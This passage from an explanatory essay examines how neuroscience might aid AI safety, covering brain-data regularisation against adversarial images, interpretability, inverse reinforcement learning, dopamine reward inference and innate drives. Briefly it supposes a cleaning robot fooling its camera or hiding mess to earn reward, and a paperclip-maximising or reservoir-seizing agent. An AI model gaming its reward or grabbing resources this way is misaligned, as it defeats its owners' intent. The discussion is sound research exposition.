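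The benefit from mouse V1 may also come from something quite simple. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) compared the V1 similarities with the similarity of the raw pixels and found a correlation of 0.83. Pixel similarity mostly reflects where the light and dark areas are. If that is what makes the network more robust, a developer could get much of the benefit without recording from a mouse. Li and colleagues said it was unclear which aspects of the neural responses helped.

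### Macaque neurons

Macaque vision is much closer to human vision. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) first compared 30 existing image networks with recordings of 102 neurons in macaque V1. The better a network explained the neurons' responses, the better it withstood weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

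The researchers then replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of V1. The model starts with filters that respond to stripes of various sizes and angles, in proportions taken from published measurements of real neurons. Next come two types of unit, each modelled on a type of V1 cell. Finally, the model adds random noise, because real neurons respond a little differently each time. Training adjusts only the later stages of the network. Here a region-level model serves directly as a component of an AI system.

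The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that four versions of the network ResNet50 labelled correctly. The attacks were *white-box*, so the attacker could use the network's internal weights. The last row comes from subtracting the losses that Dapello and colleagues report for the version without noise.

| Version | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
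| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| V1 front end | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| V1 front end without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

This result is impressive because the V1 front end nearly matched adversarial training under attack, lost much less accuracy on clean photographs and needed no compute-intensive extra training. But the attacks were small. The $L_\infty$ attacks changed no pixel value by more than 1/255, while the adversarially trained network had been trained against changes four times as large.

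Much of the gain comes from the noise. Without it, the network with the V1 front end is only four points better than the ordinary network under attack. But adding the same noise to an ordinary first stage gave less than half of the improvement across attacks and corruptions, so the V1 filters matter too. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during the attack, the network kept over half of its gain, so the noise did more than confuse the attacker. Training with it had apparently made the later stages more robust. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), Piper, Oliveira and Marques extended the front end to include the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex, aiming to improve robustness to corrupted images.

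The macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and its activity reflects what an object is more than where its edges are. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained a network to match IT activity as well as to classify images. According to Mineault and colleagues' summary, the recordings covered 188 neurons and 2,880 images. Accuracy under a weak $L_\infty$ attack rose by 20.9 percentage points on images of the same type and by 11.1 points on everyday photographs from another collection. The smaller gain is perhaps the more useful number, because deployed classifiers have to handle images other than those the monkey saw.

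*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) used the approach that Li and colleagues had rejected, training a network to predict the responses of individual neurons while it learned to classify. Mineault and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on corrupted images by 9 points, using data from 458 neurons in macaque V1 and about 24,000 images. They conclude from all these experiments that nobody yet has a theory of why the method works.

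### The comparison with adversarial training

Most of these gains are relative to a network with no defence. That is a weak baseline, because an undefended network fails under almost any attack and almost any change to its training helps a little. A developer who cares about attacks would use adversarial training anyway, so they need to know whether brain data adds any robustness beyond that.

Mineault and colleagues tested this in a simulation. As a stand-in for a brain with unlimited recording time, they used a small network that they had made robust by adversarial training. This "teacher" labelled simple one-dimensional patterns derived from handwritten digits. They trained some "student" networks on the teacher's labels alone, and others on the labels plus the similarities between the teacher's internal responses to clean patterns, much as Li and colleagues had done with the mouse's responses.

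With the smallest training set, students that learned only from labels scored 45% under attack, and students that also matched the teacher's internal activity scored 62%. Adversarial training without matching did better, at 68%, and adding matching to it raised the score by at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues note that a developer could get a similar gain by roughly doubling the computation used for adversarial training.

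The simulation also favored the matching method by giving the students perfect measurements of the teacher's activity. When Mineault and colleagues repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the measurements, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, which is a reason to build good twins before trying this. The simulation provides little evidence about how large the benefit from a real brain would be, though, because the teacher's robustness came from adversarial training. A brain might be robust for other reasons and provide a larger benefit.

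Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) used stronger attacks in a later study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They scored 118 existing vision models on 106 benchmarks from a library called Brain-Score and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Some of these attacks use the network's internal gradients (the directions in which small changes to the image most affect the answer), and others use only its outputs. The variety matters because a defence can hide the gradients without removing the weakness, which is called *gradient masking*. Attacks that rely on gradients then fail, and the network looks safer than it is.

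Average similarity to recorded neurons explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness between models. Similarity to human behaviour predicted robustness less well, and many of the behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with it under the stronger attacks. This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.85 from 2020, which corresponds to 72%, but the discrepancy is probably partly due to Hoak and colleagues averaging over many benchmarks. One of the individual benchmarks that predicted robustness well used V1 responses to textures, the same type of data Dapello and colleagues had used. Benchmarks that measure whether a model recognises objects by shape rather than texture also predicted it well. So a model's resemblance to the brain may matter for robustness mainly in a few specific respects.

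Hoak and colleagues dropped all seven models with the V1 front end because AutoAttack didn't run properly on them, and they suggest that gradient masking had exaggerated the earlier results. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they didn't show that the front end fails. Dapello and colleagues had anticipated the problem, so they passed gradients all the way through the front end and averaged ten samples at each step to cancel the noise. They also checked that larger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as should happen when an attack is working.

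Other recent work suggests that a network can become more robust without becoming more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with macaque V4 and IT, using a measure based on the decisions each system's activity would support. The robust networks had become less like ordinary networks, but they were no closer to the monkey than ordinary networks were. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a related claim about human categories in its title.

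None of this rules out a benefit from brain data. Hoak and colleagues compared existing models, and the 2025 measurements test whether robustness produces resemblance to the brain, while a developer would want to know whether resemblance produces robustness. Researchers could settle the matter by adding a good twin's responses to the training of the best adversarially trained classifier and running the strongest available attacks, with shuffled brain data and pixel similarity as controls.

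### Whether brains are robust

All of this assumes that brains resist adversarial examples. In one sense they do by definition, because researchers call an image adversarial when a network misclassifies it and people don't. But the attacker designed the image for the network, with full knowledge of its weights. Nobody has that kind of access to a person's brain, so these images are a harder test for the network than for people.

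Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tried to make it fairer by attacking a monkey's neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of a macaque, where each site picks up a few neighbouring neurons. For site $i$, they wanted the largest change in its response $r_i$ that any small change to an image could cause, averaged over images and divided by the site's normal variation $\sigma_i$:

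$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\right]$$

The researchers couldn't calculate the most that an image change could disturb a living neuron, so they used a model of the 21 sites. Each day they used the model to compute the image changes that should disturb each site most, showed the monkey the original and altered images for a tenth of a second each, and retrained the model on the responses. The changes became steadily more effective over six days, and the smallest had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second.

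The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary image network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because a better model of the monkey would have found better attacks. The sites responded even to changes with an $L_2$ size of 1, which on a standard image is less than one brightness step per pixel value if spread evenly. People who looked for changes of this size spotted them 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

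Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that fragile neurons don't imply fragile perception. If the monkey still saw the right object, as they assume, its brain must identify the object's category by combining the responses of many neurons rather than relying on single ones. If a decision depends on the average response of a thousand neurons, an image that pushes one of them through its whole range moves that average by only a thousandth of the range.

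The reply seems right about what the experiment shows, but the experiment doesn't show that monkeys are robust, because Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time. Someone who wanted to fool the animal would target the combined signal, as attacks on artificial networks do, by pushing many neurons slightly in the same direction. Guo and colleagues left open whether a later stage corrects the errors or primate vision is less robust than people think.

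Studies of people don't settle how robust human vision is to adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) reported that images made to fool several networks could also fool people who saw them only briefly. Guo and colleagues point out that the changes were large, up to 32 brightness steps per value, or about 49 by the $L_2$ measure. A change of more than 20 by that measure is enough to paste a faint picture of the other object into the image. A study of monkeys used changes between 21 and 43, which people can plainly see. These studies show that fairly large changes can sway primate vision, but they didn't search for the worst possible small ones. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked large-scale tests of human susceptibility and recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images.

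The findings in IT also affect how much developers can expect from neural-data regularisation. If single neurons are no more robust than the units of a well-defended network, copying them one by one offers no advantage. Any advantage must come from how a large population works together. The similarity method captures the population's overall pattern, but the macaque experiments used only 102 to 458 neurons. Lonnqvist and colleagues doubt that such small samples capture much of a code spread across the cortex, and recommend larger recordings and more tests of behaviour.

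### Checking explanations in a living animal

A sensory twin could be useful for safety even if it never makes classifiers more robust. *Interpretability* researchers, who study the inner workings of AI networks, produce explanations such as "this unit detects dogs", but they often struggle to tell whether an explanation is true or merely plausible. With a twin, they can test an explanation of the network by using it to make predictions about the animal.

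Two studies in 2019 tested models of visual cortex by using them to design images and then showing those images to animals. Walker and colleagues trained a network on the responses of neurons in mouse V1 and used it to compute the image that should excite each neuron most. When shown to the same mice, the images strongly excited their target neurons, and many were more complicated than the striped patches that textbooks associate with V1. Bashivan and colleagues used a similar method in macaque V4 and drove chosen neurons beyond the levels that natural photographs had produced. They also tried to excite one group of neurons while keeping others quiet, which is a harder test because the model has to predict all of their responses correctly.

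In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an $L_2$ change of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site in IT respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it did to its preferred category. With a change of 10, firing rose to about 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, and the altered images usually didn't look like that category. A neuroscientist who saw a site fire most for pressure gauges and least for dogs might call it a gauge detector. That explanation would summarise the site's responses to ordinary photographs but give wrong predictions for slightly altered ones.

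Interpretability researchers often name a unit in the same way, by looking at the inputs that excite it most, so the result should make them cautious too. They could use twins to compare methods. They would use each method to explain the same unit in the twin, predict from each explanation which new images should excite the unit and which shouldn't, and test those predictions first on the twin and then in the animal. If a prediction fails on the twin, the explanation is wrong. If it holds on the twin but fails in the animal, the explanation may accurately describe a twin that models the animal poorly. A method that repeatedly passed both tests would deserve more trust when applied to an AI system.

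It is uncertain how well success at interpreting models of sensory cortex would carry over to language models. Explaining what excites a neuron in V1 is easier than finding out whether a language model is lying, and an interpretability method could be good at the first task and useless at the second. Two networks can also predict the same neuron equally well by different means, so agreement with the animal supports an explanation of what a neuron responds to more than an explanation of how the circuit computes it.

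### Seeing correctly and wanting the wrong thing

Better perception does help with some failures of specification. Suppose a cleaning robot learns by trial and error and earns a reward whenever a camera system judges the room to be tidy. The robot may stumble on an arrangement of objects that fools the camera system, in effect an unintended adversarial attack. A more robust camera system would make such arrangements harder to find. Mineault and colleagues also expect AI systems to misread human instructions less often if they perceive the world somewhat as people do. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) links similarity to early visual cortex with another kind of reliability, in which a model that handles both images and text resists users' attempts to mislead it about what an image shows.

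But the robot could also push all the mess into a cupboard. The camera system would then correctly report that the floor was clear. Better vision won't fix this, because the mistake is in what the owner chose to reward.

Reliable sight makes a system with bad goals more dangerous. A drone that can recognise a face through fog, or despite a patterned scarf worn to confuse it, will be better at finding dissidents.

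## What models of reward circuits could teach about human values

Reward circuits influence what an animal pursues more than visual cortex does, so a model of them might help with specification, where better vision helps only a little. But knowing how humans come to have values is different from having those values. A con artist, for example, may understand guilt very well and exploit it in other people without feeling any himself.

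The makers of a reward-circuit model can at most learn from it how human values arise, and they then have to decide what to build. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes as better or worse for an agent. Mineault and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the reward functions in human brains, they could build the desirable ones into AI systems and leave out those behind, for example, aggression or the pursuit of power. Copying goals may also generalise better than copying behaviour, since an agent that has only learned what people did can fail in a situation that nobody has faced before.

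### What behaviour leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what an agent, such as a person, values from how it behaves. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. They suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This gives a usable answer but not necessarily the true one, because people often choose between options they value almost equally.

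Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. Varied observations remove some of the rest. Researchers learn more if the woman walks two miles to return a wallet than if she returns it to a house she was about to pass anyway. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if researchers observe an agent in environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, the reward they infer will carry over to new environments, even if they haven't identified it completely.

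More observations don't solve a deeper problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raised. People make systematic mistakes, so anyone who wants to infer their values also has to infer how they turn values into actions. Let $R$ be a person's reward function, $p$ the "planner" that turns it into behaviour, with all its biases, and $\pi$ a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. Then

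$$\pi = p(R)$$

Even someone who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't recover $R$ from it, because any reward function can produce the same behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Suppose the woman returns every wallet she finds. She might want to be honest and be good at acting on her wishes. She might want the money and always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she might want nothing and return wallets by reflex. All three accounts predict the same actions in every situation, so observing more of her actions wouldn't show which is true.

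Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The account on which the woman always acts against her own wishes is the sensible account with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple. The account on which she wants nothing is probably simpler than the true one, since it doesn't have to separate her biases from her values. An AI that accepted the account with the minus signs would try to bring about whatever she most wanted to avoid.

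People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake, and that an AI would need some too. They think a few modest assumptions might be enough.

In practice, researchers assume a simple planner, usually one that tends to choose better options but makes random errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will have a completely accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. One of their examples is impatience. Suppose a man prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. Most models assume that each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor $\gamma$. His first choice then implies $110\gamma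 < 100$, and his second implies $110\gamma > 100$. Researchers who keep the model have to explain the contradiction some other way, perhaps by deciding that he values money received today for its own sake.

It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model of behaviour leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward or a badly wrong one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models produced large errors, though improving the models reduced the errors. They also point out that how much such errors matter depends on the purpose. A false account of a person's motives may be good enough for training a robot to imitate that person, but not for finding out what the person wants.

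### Working backwards from dopamine

Recordings from the valuation system could narrow the options because they show some of what happens between reward and choice. If the woman really wanted the money and always acted against her own wishes, her dopamine neurons should fire less when the wallet's owner unexpectedly turns out to be at home, which researchers could check. Someone might defend this account by claiming that these neurons fire more when things turn out worse than expected, but that would imply that thirsty people hate water, since their dopamine neurons fire more when they unexpectedly get some. Researchers still need a normative assumption, but they can choose one that hardly anyone disputes and apply it to disputed cases.

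According to Mineault and colleagues, most studies have inferred rewards from behaviour alone and only afterwards compared them with neural data. They would like researchers to use recordings of brain activity in the inference itself, and suggest that it may even be possible to recover rewards directly from dopamine.

In the standard model, the reward prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

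Here $s$ is the situation the animal or person was in, and $s'$ is the one they have just entered. $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the total future reward they expect from each situation, and $r$ is the reward they received on the way from one to the other. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of waiting. If dopamine neurons signal $\delta$, and researchers also know the two expectations, they can solve for the reward:

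$$r = \delta - \gamma V(s') + V(s)$$

Suppose that the woman climbs a steep hill to the owner's house. At the bottom she expects 2 units of future reward, and at the top, where she can see a light in the window, she expects 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a dopamine signal of $\delta = 0.5$,

$$r = 0.5 - 0.9 \times 3 + 2 = -0.2$$

The climb itself was slightly unpleasant, and her dopamine neurons fired more only because her prospects had improved. But if the researchers miss the light in the window and assume that she still expects 2, they get

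$$r = 0.5 - 0.9 \times 2 + 2 = 0.7$$

and conclude that she enjoys climbing hills. They would make a similar mistake if they misjudged the scale of the signal, because nobody knows in advance how many extra spikes correspond to one unit of reward. With the correct expectations but $\delta$ taken as 1.0 instead of 0.5, the reward comes out as 0.3, which also has the wrong sign.

Better recordings of dopamine alone can't fix the problem with expectations. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number, subtract it from the expectations, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. The added terms cancel:

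$$\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \gamma\left[V(s') - \Phi(s')\right] - \left[V(s) - \Phi(s)\right] = \delta$$

The mistake about the hill is an example, with $\Phi$ equal to 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The two accounts predict the same dopamine signals. They also predict the same choices, because on the mistaken account a penalty for leaving the hilltop exactly cancels the pleasure of reaching it.

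An engineer who copied either complete reward function into an AI would therefore get the same behaviour from it. But the proposal is to keep some human rewards and discard others, and an engineer who kept "climbing is good" but discarded the penalty would build a machine that climbs hills for no reason. To select rewards safely, researchers also need a separate measure of what the person expects. The orbitofrontal cortex is a natural place to look for one, but researchers would then have to model more of the valuation system than its dopamine neurons.

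Even a correct estimate of $r$ may not match what someone values. Some Parkinson's patients gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. They presumably find gambling rewarding in the formula's sense, but many of them wish they didn't. An AI that tried to increase the rewards in their brains would help them gamble. To learn which urges the patients endorse, researchers have to ask them or model how people judge their own desires, which is much harder than measuring dopamine.

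### Needs that rise and fall

In a typical experiment, the reward is a drop of juice, and the experimenter knows exactly when it arrives. But the juice is rewarding only because the animal's brain treats it as good, so the reward that matters is internal. Mineault and colleagues list several other ways real rewards differ from the single fixed $r$ in textbooks. People have separate drives for food, water, sleep, sex, affection and social recognition, among other things, and these drives change over a lifetime and with social context.

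Many of these rewards are also *homeostatic*: they depend on how far the body is from the state it needs. In a simple model, someone who is $h$ glasses of water short feels a discomfort of $h^2$, and the reward for drinking a glass is the fall in discomfort. If they are three glasses short, the next glass is worth $9 - 4 = 5$. If they are one short, it is worth $1 - 0 = 1$, and if they aren't thirsty, it is worth $0 - 1 = -1$. If researchers averaged the value of water over the day, their figure would be wrong most of the time.

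Rewards that fade as a need is met are attractive for safety. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Mineault and colleagues point out that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less reward from each extra paperclip and would probably stop well before that. This seems right for present needs, but an agent may also care about future ones. If it wanted its need for water met permanently, it could have a reason to seize a whole reservoir, even though it would never want to drink it all.

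Some rewards hardly fade as people get more of them. Food stays rewarding for longer than water does because the body can store energy as fat. Mineault and colleagues cite a speculation that the brain handles money through the same pathways as these longer-lasting rewards. If so, copying human drives into an AI would not always give it moderate drives.

Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. Research that Mineault and colleagues cite links them to several dimensions of reward, and to the range of rewards that might follow an action as well as the average. The formula may therefore need a separate $r$ and $V$ for each group of neurons. Their example of an animal balancing its needs is a thirsty zebra deciding whether to drink from a water hole full of crocodiles. As it approaches, neurons that respond to water might signal +0.5 while others that respond to danger signal −0.5. A recording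 that averaged the two would show zero, hiding the conflict between thirst and danger.

The signals also vary from one occasion to the next. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this as a hint that the reward for an action may itself be random. Suppose one wallet owner always gives the finder £20, while another gives £40 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average is the same, but a cautious person would prefer the first owner. Methods that match only average rewards can miss this difference, so Wu and colleagues infer a distribution of rewards for each action.

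Let $F_E(z)$ be the chance that the observed agent's total reward is $z$ or less, and $F_\pi(z)$ the same chance for an AI that is learning to imitate it. The method looks for rewards under which

$$F_E(z) \le F_\pi(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

This means that, for any level of reward, the observed agent is at least as likely as the imitator to exceed it. The AI also improves its own behaviour, and the two steps alternate. Wu and colleagues report good results on artificial problems, simulated robots, and real behavioural and brain data.

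The method still relies on assumptions about how the agent plans. In most of the main experiments, Wu and colleagues had the imitator focus on the worst 5% of outcomes, so they chose its attitude to risk instead of inferring it. Some of the apparent randomness in dopamine may also come from needs that nobody measured. For example, a mouse values its tenth drink less than its first because it is less thirsty, but a researcher who ignores thirst will mistake the difference for chance.

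Social rewards, such as affection, recognition and parental care, probably matter most for alignment. Food pathways are relatively well known, partly because obesity treatments target them, but Mineault and colleagues say that much less is known about social rewards. Researchers have begun to trace the circuits behind separate rewards in fruit flies and in the mouse brain areas that regulate social needs.

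If the need for company works like thirst, one kind of model could cover both, with contact more rewarding after time alone. But a lonely mouse or person may seek company without caring how the other is doing. A complete model of the loneliness circuit could therefore leave out most of what people hope to find in human social motives.

### Comparing networks with brains

Researchers can also look for the brain's objectives without recording rewards. They train artificial networks on various objectives, such as naming objects or predicting the next word, and compare each network's internal activity with brain recordings. If the networks trained on one objective matched the brain much better than the rest, that would suggest that the brain has a similar objective. Brain-Score, the library of benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues used in their study of robustness, ranks models by how well they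 match the brain.

The ranking can reveal the brain's objectives only if some models match the brain clearly better than others. Mineault and colleagues plotted scores on nine visual datasets over time and found that, as of 2024, they had been flat for about six years even as people submitted new models. AI systems often master other benchmarks within a few years. Larger networks matched brains only slightly better than smaller ones, and according to earlier work they cite, image classifiers had become less like the brain as they became more accurate.

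They offer several possible explanations. The models may be too similar to one another, since engineers built most of them for similar purposes. The scores may be too noisy, because small changes in how researchers calculate them can reorder the models. The tests may also fail to distinguish between objectives. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke no German, so their brains were not translating it. Many objectives seem to produce the same useful knowledge of language, so a match between a model and the brain is weak evidence about the brain's objective.

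Mineault and colleagues recommend tests that can tell models apart, a wider variety of models, and experiments that intervene in living brains. In flies, researchers have combined a connectome with models and interventions to work out the processing steps behind particular behaviours. These suggestions are reasonable, but better scores on vision or language tests would mainly show what a region learns to represent, not what the person wants.

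### Mammalian values

If an adult human's values are too complicated to read off directly, starting with the simpler drives that evolved first might help. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes that human values have three sources: drives that all mammals share, human thought, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the shared drives, it uses a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven. Several of these systems involve the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain.

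| System | What it drives | Where it mainly sits |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploration, and the pursuit of whatever the other systems need | Dopamine pathways of the midbrain and striatum |
| Rage | Attacks on a particular threat | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| Fear | Freezing, then flight | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| Lust | Courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
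| Care | Tenderness, especially towards offspring | Hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| Panic and grief | Distress at separation | Periaqueductal grey, septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Bonding and practising skills | Less certain, but includes the thalamus |

Sarma and Hay want an AI to start with a rough idea of human values and refine it by watching people, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Their example is a household robot that notices that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't realise that the family loves it. A robot that already expected mammals to form attachments would need less evidence to recognise this.

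A starting assumption from neuroscience makes learning safer only if it is right. Suppose that each time the robot sees the family play with the dog, the odds that the dog is a companion rather than food triple, and that the robot must not act until those odds are at least 999 to 1. Starting from even odds, it needs seven observations. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the dog is a companion, it needs three, and if it starts with the same odds that the dog is food, it needs eleven.

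That concern is serious because Sarma and Hay acknowledge competing theories in the sciences they draw on. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) also describes major controversies in these fields. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) calls for researchers to repeat the most important studies before building on them. It also revises the list of sources of human values, which now places family membership, storytelling and gift-giving under reward systems that humans share with other mammals but have elaborated, and puts the results of deliberation about values in a separate category.

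Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared foundation could resolve some disagreements. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant will suit both. Conflicts between cultures might sometimes be resolved in the same way. Some surely would be, but two people can share all seven drives and still disagree about the £200, because a thief who steals to feed his children is acting on care as much as the owner who needs the money for hers.

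In 2016, Sarma and Hay imagined an AI with a mammalian core that would learn the finer points of human values from all of literature and film. Language models have since learned much of this from text without such a core, so the core's remaining contribution might be a motive to act on that knowledge. The core would also bring rage and fear. Rage and fear involve different parts of the same three structures, so an engineer might struggle to remove one without disturbing the other.

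### Byrnes's steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more detailed account of how such motives arise. As Mineault and colleagues summarise it, he divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, about 96% of the brain by his rough estimate. It starts with almost no content and learns during the person's life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits set largely by genes. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem, and so determines what the person comes to want.

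On this view, researchers should look for human values in the learning rules, the experiences that train the brain and, above all, the steering subsystem's innate drives, rather than in the adult cortex, which is far too complicated. Byrnes focuses mainly on the social instincts that eventually lead people to care about one another. He proposes reverse-engineering these instincts, editing them and installing them in an AI that learns much as a brain does.

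This gives region-level models a better role than before. On Byrnes's account, a model of the hypothalamus might contain the common starting point from which human characters develop. It would not inherit any particular person's character, but it would not need to, and it would be smaller than a model of the cortex. As supporting evidence, Mineault and colleagues mention that in recent atlases of the brain's cells, most of the genetic variety is in cell types below the cortex, as one might expect if genes specify those circuits in more detail.

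The hardest part to explain is how a simple innate circuit can reward concern for other people. The hypothalamus can detect thirst from the blood, but it can't detect from the blood that the owner of a lost wallet is upset. The woman learned what lost property means, and her cortex stores that knowledge in patterns that differ from anyone else's. An innate circuit has to respond to the right patterns even though evolution couldn't specify them in advance. Evolution could build in responses to faces, cries and touch, so these probably help at first. But the woman has never met the owner, so her concern must have spread well beyond such signals. Engineers would need to understand how that happens to know what to install.

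The division may also be too clean. People who suffered vmPFC damage early in childhood had an intact hypothalamus and brainstem, as far as anyone reported, but at least two of them grew up without empathy. That is compatible with Byrnes's view, since a steering signal is useless if the parts that should learn from it are missing. But it means a good model of the steering subsystem isn't enough. The AI also needs a learning system that responds to the signals as a human cortex would, and a network designed by engineers might develop quite different motives from the same rewards.

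Editing out an instinct such as aggression could also weaken traits that people admire, since some of them may depend on it. A parent who defends a child is angry as well as caring, and anger at unfairness makes people punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Removing one drive could change the effects of the others in ways that are difficult to predict. Researchers could test edits in simulated animals first, but the good behavior of a simulated mouse in a cage would give little indication of how an edited AI would act if it controlled a bank account.

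### From mice to people

The learning rule seems to carry over reasonably well from mice to people. Brain imaging has found prediction-error signals in the human striatum like those electrodes detect in animals, and hunger and thirst work through similar deep brain structures in both species. So experiments on mice may well show how rewards change human behaviour, and perhaps how several needs compete.

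What counts as a reward carries over less well, especially between individuals of a social species. Mice rely heavily on smell to recognise one another, and nothing in their social life corresponds to human concern about a stranger's bank cards. Mineault and colleagues give dogs as a more encouraging example, because dogs and people share basic circuits for social life, and domestication adapted the dogs' circuits to make them good at reading human cues. They hope for a similar "AI domestication". But while the shared circuits provided a starting point, much of the dogs' change came from people breeding the friendliest ones for thousands of years, and those people could see which dogs bit.

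People also acquire rewards that no gene specifies, but the best-understood example comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises for weeks and compares its own singing with the memory. Its dopamine neurons signal a prediction error for its own notes within a small fraction of a second. Brain areas that learned the tutor's song make the comparison and send the result to the older reward circuits. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may learn to value money, or a style of music, in a similar way.

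If human values work like this, culture supplies the standard against which the brain judges its own actions, much as the tutor supplies the song, and doesn't just add detail to innate drives. The woman may feel a small reward when she hands back the wallet because she has lived up to what her parents taught her. With a different upbringing, the same circuit could have given her the same reward for outwitting strangers.

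A model of a songbird's reward circuit would explain how the bird comes to prefer one song, but researchers would have to listen to the bird's tutor to learn which song. Similarly, the values of an AI with human social instincts would also depend on what it experienced and whom it learned from. Its makers would have to choose both without having observed such a system develop over the length of a childhood.

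## Training AI on brain recordings or on human behaviour

Developers can also train an AI on the results of human judgment without copying, or even understanding, the circuits behind it. The training data can be recordings of people's brains or records of what they say and do. Brain recordings capture part of the brain in some detail. Behaviour gives only indirect evidence about the brain, but the whole brain, including the valuation system, helps to produce it.

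### Tuning speech models to brain scans

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further on a smaller set of data. To fine-tune a network on brain recordings, researchers scan people while they listen or read, feed the network the same material and train it to predict the scans. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) describes an early attempt with the language model BERT and people reading a chapter of a book. The fine-tuned model predicted activity in language areas better than the original did. Developers, however, also want the network to get better at something other than predicting brain activity.

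In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) looked for such a benefit in three speech models: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and part of Whisper. They used fMRI scans of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of podcast stories. They kept only data from the small cubes of brain tissue that responded fairly reliably, 30,000 to 50,000 per person. Most of these cubes were in the late language regions, parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes that help process meaning. The rest were in the auditory cortex.

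For each 16-second stretch of audio, the network produces a series of outputs $o_1, \dots, o_N$. The method averages them and applies a table of weights $W$ to predict the activity $y$ in all the cubes at once:

$$\hat y = W\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} o_k, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\hat y - y\|^2$$

Training adjusts $W$ and most of the network's own layers. The researchers then use the altered network, without $W$, for other tasks.

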